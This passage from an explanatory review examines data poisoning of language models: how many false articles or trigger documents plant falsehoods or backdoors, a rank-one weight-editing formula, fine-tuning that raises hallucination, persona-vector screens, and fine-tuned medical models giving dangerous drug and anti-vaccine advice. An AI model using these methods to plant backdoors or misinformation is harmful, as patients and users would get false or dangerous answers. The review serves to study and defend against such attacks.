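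Researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, poisoned some of them and left others as controls. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They then trained six poisoned models and one clean model, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics. According to the technology site TechSpot, they also produced more harmful text about medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

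*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* tested models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens, to find the smallest dose of false text that significantly increased harmful responses. People reviewed hundreds of passages that the models wrote in response to short prompts about symptoms, risks and treatments. The paper's supplement gives the smallest dose as 0.001% of tokens, which is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles of average length.

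At this dose, over 7% of answers contained false information, according to TechSpot. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase over the clean model as 4.8%, which almost certainly means percentage points. A relative increase of 4.8% would be a change from about 6.7% to 7%, which reviewers could not have distinguished from chance in a few hundred passages. The clean model's rate was therefore probably between 2% and 3%, and the poisoning roughly tripled it.

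The clean model was not trained on the thousands of extra articles written by GPT-3.5, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the articles' falsehoods from that of their style. A matched control, trained in the same way on true versions of the same articles, would have separated the two. Style is unlikely to explain a tripling of harmful answers, but it could account for some of the increase.

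Standard tests did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned and clean models performed about equally on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These exams cover all of medicine, so few questions concern any one poisoned topic. Models this small, with no fine-tuning, also probably score little better than chance on these benchmarks, so the poison has little accuracy to reduce.

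Fine-tuning a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce harmful responses. Neither did prompting for evidence-based answers or placing a relevant research abstract before the question. The last two results are weak evidence about chatbots, because these models had not been trained to follow instructions.

Alber and colleagues had more success with a screen that checks a passage after the model has written it. GPT-4 first breaks the passage into simple medical claims, each with two concepts and a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. Software then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships taken from published research. If it finds no match, it treats the claim as false.

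The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. Its precision was 80.3%, so about one flagged passage in five was harmless. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. One likely reason for these false positives is that no knowledge graph contains every true medical relationship.

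The screen's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful passages caught, was 85.7%, but harmful passages were so common in the test that flagging every passage would have scored about 83%. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, as in the experiment at 0.001%, only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful. The screen could help a doctor decide what to check, but it would block too many correct answers to work as an automatic filter.

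### Why 250 documents were enough for a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a much smaller share of poison can work, although they planted random text rather than false claims. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then hundreds of random tokens.

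With 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, models of every size produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

The researchers suggest that large models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so no clean document teaches the model a different way to continue after it. By contrast, if planted text gives the wrong capital for France, every page with the right capital counteracts it, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages. The gibberish is also not a hallucination, because it is neither fluent nor believable.

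The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the training data also included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

More recent work shows that the share of poisoned examples can still matter when their number is near the minimum needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer someone named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough and 400 were not. With 500, adding clean examples weakened the effect once a batch (the group of examples used for each adjustment to the model) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. The minimum also appeared to depend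 on the batch size, so neither 250 nor 500 is a general threshold.

A complicated behaviour may need far more poisoned data, and it must also survive later training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked triggers for agents, models that carry out tasks, through several stages of later training. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each of these lower doses was tested in only one training run, but even 0.0005% is about three times the share that was enough in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models.

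### Count or share

Whether to measure the amount of poisoned text as a count or as a share of the corpus depends on how much of the clean text counteracts it. If an attacker adds random text to lower a model's general quality, all the clean text counteracts it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures this damage against the share of corrupted tokens. It finds that larger models are more sensitive to a given share, and that sensitivity also changes as training continues.

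For planted preferences, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues report their doses as shares, but they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into token counts. This allows a comparison of models of different sizes that saw about the same amount of poison.

| Model size | Dose (share of tokens) | Dose (number of tokens) | Shift before fine-tuning |
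|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

In each pair, poison makes up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's training data, yet the shift is almost the same. This extends the finding about triggers to poison made of ordinary sentences, at least before fine-tuning. But the corpus probably contained few documents that compared Boeing with Airbus on the relevant points, so there was little other text to offset the planted text.

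A well-known fact is a harder target. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents that give a false date for a battle, each as long as the ones Souly and colleagues used. Suppose also that 100 documents in every 12 billion tokens of ordinary text give the true date. The table compares the effect on the training corpora of their smallest and largest models.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
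|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Planted share of all tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents with the true date | 100 | about 2,170 |
| Planted share of documents giving a date | 71% | 10% |

A model that repeats the most common version would give the false date in the first case and the true one in the second. The attacker would need about 5,400 documents to keep a 71% majority in the larger corpus. In this example, the model's answer depends on the attacker's share of the documents about that fact, not on the number of false documents or their share of the whole corpus.

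One experiment supports the idea that overriding a common fact takes more than a few hundred false examples. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained existing models on sentences that gave the wrong capital for a country. With 500 such sentences per country, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, eight models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The experiment added single sentences to models that had already been pretrained, so it does not establish the minimum number of false documents needed during pretraining.

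The same question affects how large an attack on a bigger medical model would need to be. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, assuming the necessary share stays at 0.001%. If the necessary count stayed the same instead, about 1,750 articles would be enough. The higher figure is more plausible for common treatments, because a larger corpus contains more correct text about them. The lower figure could apply to a rare drug that almost nobody else has written about.

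## How a planted falsehood changes answers and decisions

Most experiments with planted facts compare the probabilities a model assigns to a true and a false answer to one question. This comparison is precise and takes little compute, but it can mislead about what the model will decide. Some models assign the false answer a higher probability but rarely act on it, and others make wrong decisions even though they assign the true answer a higher probability.

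### Measuring a preference between two answers

After a prompt such as "The capital of France is", researchers compare a true answer with a false one by subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them:

difference = ln p(true answer) − ln p(false answer)

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Marseille 3%. The difference between their log probabilities is ln 0.60 − ln 0.03 ≈ 3.0, so Paris is 20 times as likely. If further training changes the probabilities to 10% and 40%, the difference falls to about −1.4, and Marseille is four times as likely. Any difference below zero counts as a preference for the falsehood.

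The formula favours short answers, because the probability of a longer answer is a product of more factors. Some researchers therefore average the log-probability over an answer's tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the true answer is one token with a probability of 30%, and the false answer is two tokens with 50% each. The false answer has a probability of only 25%, but its average log-probability per token is higher.

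Neither version measures how often a model states the falsehood. If a model gave Paris a probability of 0.1% and Marseille 0.2%, it would count as preferring Marseille, although it would write neither 99.7% of the time. The test can also miss hallucinations. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on false capitals, the model stated a false one 17 times in one set of tests, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher average score.

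### Training on nothing but the tested facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked this difference during continual pretraining. They paired each of 52 facts, such as the atomic number of gold, with a plausible falsehood, and restated both versions as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these passages for 12,000 steps.

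| Share of passages that were false | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 50–100% of the passages flips more than 55% of answers, but the detailed results contradict this for 50%. With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models gave the falsehood at most a third of the time. Another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. These include evasions, partly correct answers and other errors, so the table does not give the full hallucination rate.

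Every passage in the training text concerned one of the tested facts, so "10%" in the table means that one in ten passages about those facts was false, not that 10% of web text was. An attacker could reach that share for an obscure fact with few documents, but a real update would also contain much unrelated text. Exposure was also intense, since at 1,024 tokens per step the models read about 12 million tokens, or roughly 240,000 for each fact.

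The preferences stayed stable for long periods, then flipped suddenly. When all the passages were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but at their batch size it is about a million.

The researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities to find where the false answer emerges. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers. Asked for the fastest animal, a poisoned version favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" through the first 26 layers, then switched and strongly favoured "tiger" at the end. Averaged over all 52 facts, the shift towards falsehoods also appeared mainly in the late layers. The model may therefore retain the true answer until a late layer overrides it. But the averages for the middle layers were near zero even early in training, so the method may be unable to detect an answer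 there.

Copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into the poisoned one restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. Copying worked best in the last layers, which is expected wherever the falsehood originates, because the state in those layers almost determines the next word. Copying is not a practical repair, since anyone who has the unpoisoned model could use that model instead.

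Some poisoned models gave fluent reasons for the falsehoods, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. The models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, although the training text contained no Russian. Unclear answers were more common in Russian than in English. With more training, the explanations broke down, and one model repeated "5 × 6 = 25". Training on the same few facts thousands of times may cause this breakdown, whether the facts are true or false.

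### Why a control trained on true text matters

Separating the effect of a falsehood from the effect of further training requires a matched control. Churina and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on unpoisoned text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the poisoned models of this size lost between 0.12 and 0.16 on average from a starting score of 0.53. The unpoisoned model lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17, by its later checkpoints. Churina and colleagues attribute the poisoned models' loss to poisoning, but this conclusion does not fit the unpoisoned model's results.

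The 7-billion-parameter models lost more, 0.21 to 0.27, but their loss did not grow with the share of false text. They also improved sharply on a logic test. Without an unpoisoned control of the same size, it is unclear whether the falsehoods contributed to either change.

Tian and Rizoiu built matching true and false training sets, with the same number of sentences in the same positions and the same wording except for the fact in question. One pair gives Spain's capital as either Madrid or Beijing, and another puts the spleen on the left or right side of the body. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each version and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

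| Subject of the training text | Before training | After true text | After false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |

The model scored eight points lower after training on the false spleen text, and almost as much lower after training on the true text. The 0.2-point difference between the two could be chance. Both drops are probably due to forgetting. Many skills depend on the same weights, so training on a narrow subject can damage unrelated skills. Training can also change how a model answers tests. After training on the true text about Madrid, the model chose option D 40.6% of the time, up from 24.2%.

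Comparison with a control can also reveal harm that a before-and-after comparison misses. When each question came with five worked examples, the model scored 72.1% before training, 73.2% after training on the true text about Madrid (the control), and 72.1% after training on the false text. The falsehood seems harmless when compared with the original model, but the model trained on it scored 1.2 points lower than the control. One control may not be enough, though, because in another run the model trained on true text fell to 61.1%, more than ten points below the model trained on false text.

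A study that compares a poisoned model only with the original cannot attribute a loss in general ability to the falsehood, because training on true text can also cause one. After training on true capitals, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 768 prompts that asked it to choose between A and B, and repeated a training passage instead. The poisoned version failed 648. Without the model trained on true capitals as a control, those failures would have looked like damage from false text.

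As with the medical benchmarks, few MMLU questions touch on the planted falsehood. Only six mention the spleen, and two of those concern its position. The poisoned model answered both correctly, although it preferred the false side in all 12 direct tests.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false sentences per country. In direct tests, the models nearly always preferred the false capital. For the smaller Qwen models, these sentences made up about 35% of the training tokens, a very large share. Even so, the falsehood influenced the models' decisions much less than their direct answers.

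To test decisions, the researchers designed a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model cannot see the board, but it answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. Any two cities' correct answers differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one mistake. A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France would make the rule choose Berlin every time.

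The table shows five of the eight models. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the control trained on true text and the second for the poisoned model.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in game | Correct capital chosen in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
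| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points, while accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points.

The error-correcting rule explains part of the gap between the direct tests and the game, but the form of the question also matters. When Qwen2.5-0.5B had to pick from eight named cities, it chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. On single yes-or-no questions that separated the true capital from the false one, it favoured the answer that fit the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for the controls. The model seems to have learned to complete a sentence with the false city without applying the claim consistently elsewhere.

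Many of the new errors were not the ones an attacker would want. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can choose a third city. Poisoning can therefore make a model less reliable without giving the attacker much control over its mistakes.

A correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision either. With half as many false sentences, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in nearly half the cases. But its average margin in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on the log-probability scale, so checking only which capital it preferred would miss that the preference had almost disappeared. These cases made up 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

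Asking a poisoned model for an intermediate step can also lead it to use the falsehood. One poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B model correctly answered "peso" when asked only for Chile's currency. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro. Three such models gave answers that fitted the false capital on 63 of 231 questions when they named the capital first, compared with one question when they gave only the answer.

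### False stories and varied documents

Real misinformation usually contains more than one altered fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu trained separate versions of a model on these posts, on corrected posts and on neutral text. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained each version three times and tested it on 12 questions after each run, which produced 36 answers per version. Fifteen answers from the version trained on the false posts contained claims of arson arrests, compared with three for the corrected posts and one for neutral text.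 Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that did not mention arson. Individual runs on the false posts produced between two and eight false claims in 12 answers.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others reported 13 or 133 arrests. A check that searched for the false number would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to arrest claims in seven of 12 answers, even with the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but said the people were charged led to no arrest claims.

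The models trained on corrected posts misstated the number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as those trained on the false posts (17). The models given neutral training made only two such errors, so even correct text about a subject can lead a small model to invent details.

Training a model on varied documents that support a falsehood may change its behaviour more than training it on repeated sentences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all consistent with the falsehood. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally used the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for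 a smart oven.

Most of the planted facts also persisted when researchers told the model that it had been trained on false information, or had another model argue against those facts for four turns. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text.

At least two differences could explain the contrast with Guess the Capital. The synthetic documents explained each falsehood and its consequences, while the false capitals appeared in only five sentence patterns. The model trained on the synthetic documents was also far larger. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a falsehood further than paraphrases of one description, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out model size.

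### How long planted facts last

Further training does not necessarily remove a planted falsehood. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five invented claims while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B model on other material. One was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training on 200 differently worded versions, the model could still recall the claims' unusual keywords 10,000 training steps later. It retained some of the keywords even after training on only ten versions.

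Ordinary sentences with the same keywords and scrambled versions of the claims faded sooner than the invented claims themselves. The invented claims also affected unrelated answers. After learning the claim about 79 million years, the model gave 79 as the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled. Five absurd claims are too few to establish how long a plausible falsehood would last.

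Sun and colleagues nearly erased the claims by discarding the smallest 85% of the accumulated weight changes every 500 steps. The model still learned its main task. The method probably works because a rare claim contributes little compared with the rest of the training. If so, it would also remove rare true facts, but the experiment did not test this.

Tian and Rizoiu found that correcting a planted falsehood can make a model's decisions worse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text that replaced all the true capitals of the targeted countries with false ones, then on the true capitals until it preferred them in at least 96.4% of direct tests. Before this correction, the poisoned models chose the right city in 81–94% of games. Afterwards they averaged 10.8%, slightly below chance, while controls given the same correction scored 88.4%.

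The drop was caused by the correction rather than the original poisoning, but it occurred only in models that had been poisoned. When false sentences had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Each result comes from three runs of one small model. In Llama and Gemma, correction also damaged the control models, so those experiments cannot confirm that poisoning has a lasting effect.

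### Editing weights directly

An attacker who has a model's weights can insert a falsehood without any training documents. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by changing 1.1% of the weights. Their method treats one layer as a lookup table. A vector k represents a subject, such as insulin, and a weight matrix W turns it into a second vector, Wk, which represents what the model associates with that subject. The attacker finds a vector v that leads to the false answer and replaces W with

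W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk).

Multiplying this new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the subject now leads to the falsehood. The vector u is meant to limit the effect on other subjects.

The researchers tested 1,025 false medical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high, on models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The false completions became more likely and the correct ones less likely, even when the prompt used different words. In another test, they inserted falsehoods related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and Llama-3 8B changed its answer on 36.0% of the questions. An answer can also change from wrong to right, so this figure is not an error rate. The other 64% of answers stayed the same, although the edits targeted these questions. The models predicted ordinary text as well as before, so a general test of that ability would not have detected the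 attack.

Editing needs orders of magnitude less data than fine-tuning, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). But a falsehood inserted this way may not affect much beyond the edited statement. Han and colleagues conclude that their models reasoned with the false facts, but their evidence is mainly that the generated text became more similar to the planted statement. When Slocum and colleagues used a newer editing method on Llama 3.3 70B, the false facts rarely carried over to related tasks and did not withstand challenges.

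Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, found a similar limit and large side effects. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, produced the planted answer in 72–99% of tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only 39–58% of the time on related questions. The edits left just 37–50% of unrelated answers intact, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the edits largely preserve general abilities. A third method preserved about 95% of unrelated answers but did not make the planted answer any more common.

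## Fine-tuning data that teaches a model to fabricate

Fine-tuning a model on true statements can make it give false answers, just as planting falsehoods can. If the example answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, each example trains it to give a specific answer that its existing knowledge does not support. It may then do the same on other questions.

Bad fine-tuning data can lead to three outcomes, and each needs its own test. A model may repeat a planted falsehood, which a tester can find by asking about that subject. It may guess more in general, which raises errors on questions unrelated to the training data. Or it may fail only when a prompt contains a trigger, so tests without the trigger will miss the failure.

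### True facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what had until then been a conjecture. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

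The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of facts the model didn't already know. The test questions covered other facts, so memorising the training answers could not help. The model scored highest after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training data barely changed its score.

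The harm came with longer training. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example. A version trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of questions about facts it had reliably known before, down from 95.6% at its best point. A version trained only on reliably known facts still scored 98.4% on the same questions.

Across all the training sets, test accuracy roughly followed a straight line:

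accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the data therefore costs about 0.8 points, a small loss. The damage also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though there the coefficients were only 3.2 and −3.0. This is the second outcome, a general rise in false answers, and no false statement in the data caused it.

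Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in the training data removed most of the false answers. The table shows results after 50 training passes over a set in which half the facts were unknown. Its figures are shares of all questions, converted from the published accuracy, which covers only answered questions.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
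|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled version gave about a third as many wrong answers, but its rate of correct answers fell by 4.4 points. It would therefore rank lower under the benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

### Guessing more, or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the unknown facts were left out of the training set.

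The researchers then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. With 10,000 new places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the names were realistic and by only 2.1 when they were identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers. This gap suggests that learning to answer without knowledge does not alone explain the harm, since both kinds of name should then have been equally harmful.

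The paper's explanation is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so training that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The size of the push is roughly proportional to

learning rate × overlap between the two names' internal representations.

Half-realistic names, made by replacing some of a name's pieces with random ones, caused intermediate losses, as this account predicts. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

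This is good evidence that forgetting causes many of the errors, but it does not rule out guessing as another cause. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning, so their measure cannot show whether fine-tuning made the model more likely to answer questions it never knew the answers to. The random identifiers also look nothing like the test questions, so a model that learned to guess about the identifiers might not guess on the test.

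An experiment that counted refusals supports the guessing account. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested which factual claims Qwen3-4B could recall, then fine-tuned it on answers from a public set of conversations. Their three training sets each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and differed only in which factual claims the answers kept. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

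| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet the one trained on known claims refused far more often. Unfamiliar claims in the other training answers seem to have taught the other two to answer whether or not they knew the facts. The model trained on known claims did better, but its caution left it with 37% fewer supported claims than the model trained on 50% unknown claims. The harm was not proportional to the share of unknown claims, since training on half unknown claims did about as much harm as training on all unknown claims. The answers differed somewhat in length, and the test covers one base model and one dataset.

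The distribution of the unfamiliar facts also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a model about some of them in advance. They then fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one kind, such as degree subjects, and known facts of the other three. Accuracy on the first kind fell by more than half after three passes through the data, a normal amount of training.

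A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when they were the only examples of their kind than when they were mixed with known ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own product codes could create this situation, because every code would be new to the model. Dang and colleagues found that such training weakens the model's attention to the name in the question, so it relies more on the surrounding words. Errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, which fits the interference account. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the attention and reduced the errors.

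The evidence from commercial and academic models tuned for science is less clear. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared such models with the general models they came from. The science models did worse at citing publications that exist, but their factual accuracy varied between model families. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, the citation score fell from 0.300 to 0.177 after scientific tuning, while one measure of factual accuracy barely changed (0.656 and 0.655). Nobody controlled how many of the training facts were new to these models, so unfamiliar facts are only one possible cause.

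### Predicting the effect of a training set

Checking every fact against a model's knowledge is expensive. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs for one dataset of short questions. A cheaper approach looks for a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic in 2025, called such directions persona vectors and built them for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the same recipe for hallucination:

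1. Write pairs of contrasting instructions, one that brings out hallucination and one that does not.
2. Have the model answer the same set of questions under both.
3. Use a judge model to score each answer for hallucination and for coherence, and filter the answers by these scores.
4. Record the activations at every layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
5. For each layer, subtract one group's average from the other's:

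v = average activation (hallucinated answers) − average activation (other answers).

Adding v to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it, so the direction causally influences the behaviour.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why the same vector v could predict the result of fine-tuning. Training can have nearly the same effect as adding a constant vector b to the activations on every prompt. If b is a multiple of v, fine-tuning on that data amounts to steering the model towards hallucination. A developer can therefore run candidate examples through the model before training and measure how far their activations lie along v. If they lie unusually far along it, training on them may make the model hallucinate more.

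According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a trait. *Concept Influence* combines such vectors with estimates of how each example would change the weights, and reports higher accuracy. Developers may be able to build a vector before a model is finished. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona directions within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and those directions still steered the model after all its later training.

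Work on traits other than hallucination suggests that developers can also forecast how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on some subjects and tested them on others. The rates on trained and untrained subjects often had a consistent, nearly linear relationship on a suitable scale.

A hallucination vector should be most useful against a general rise in guessing, because it is derived from answers in which the model makes things up. It cannot be used to check statements against the facts, so a screen based on it could miss a planted falsehood written in sober, consistent prose, which may produce much the same activations as a true statement of the same kind.

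### Poisoned medical advice

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can plant false advice directly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes the altered copy. The study used summaries of 1,200 hospital notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, a language model wrote a normal and a malicious answer for each of three tasks: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order.

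They also trained a control version of each model on the normal answers. In the table, the first figure is for this control and the second for the poisoned version.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends a dangerous drug combination | Recommends an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
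| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

The results for Llama-2 70B show why the comparison uses controls. The model recommended the vaccine for 8.0% of patients before any fine-tuning and 2.5% after poisoning, but the control recommended it for 86.6%.

The poisoned models gave the planted advice in response to ordinary requests, without a trigger, so this is the first outcome, repetition of planted content. The percentages are not hallucination rates, because recommending an unnecessary MRI scan is bad advice but not a false statement. Yang and colleagues did not count how many of the models' written justifications were false.

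The attack grew stronger as the poisoned share of the 1,000 training notes rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. That is far above the poisoned shares in the pretraining experiment by Alber and colleagues, but an attacker who distributes a finished model does not need to keep the share small.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoned training data barely affected GPT-4o's general medical ability, which is true of most of their comparisons. The version trained to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its control on all three benchmarks. But training the model to advise against vaccines lowered its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, from 73.6% to 69.9%. The poisoned drug data lowered the score on PubMedQA, which uses questions about research papers, from 67.7% to 61.2%. Both drops are more than three times the standard error,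 so they are probably not due to chance, but they are too small for a hospital to notice without an unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison.

### Poison that waits for a trigger

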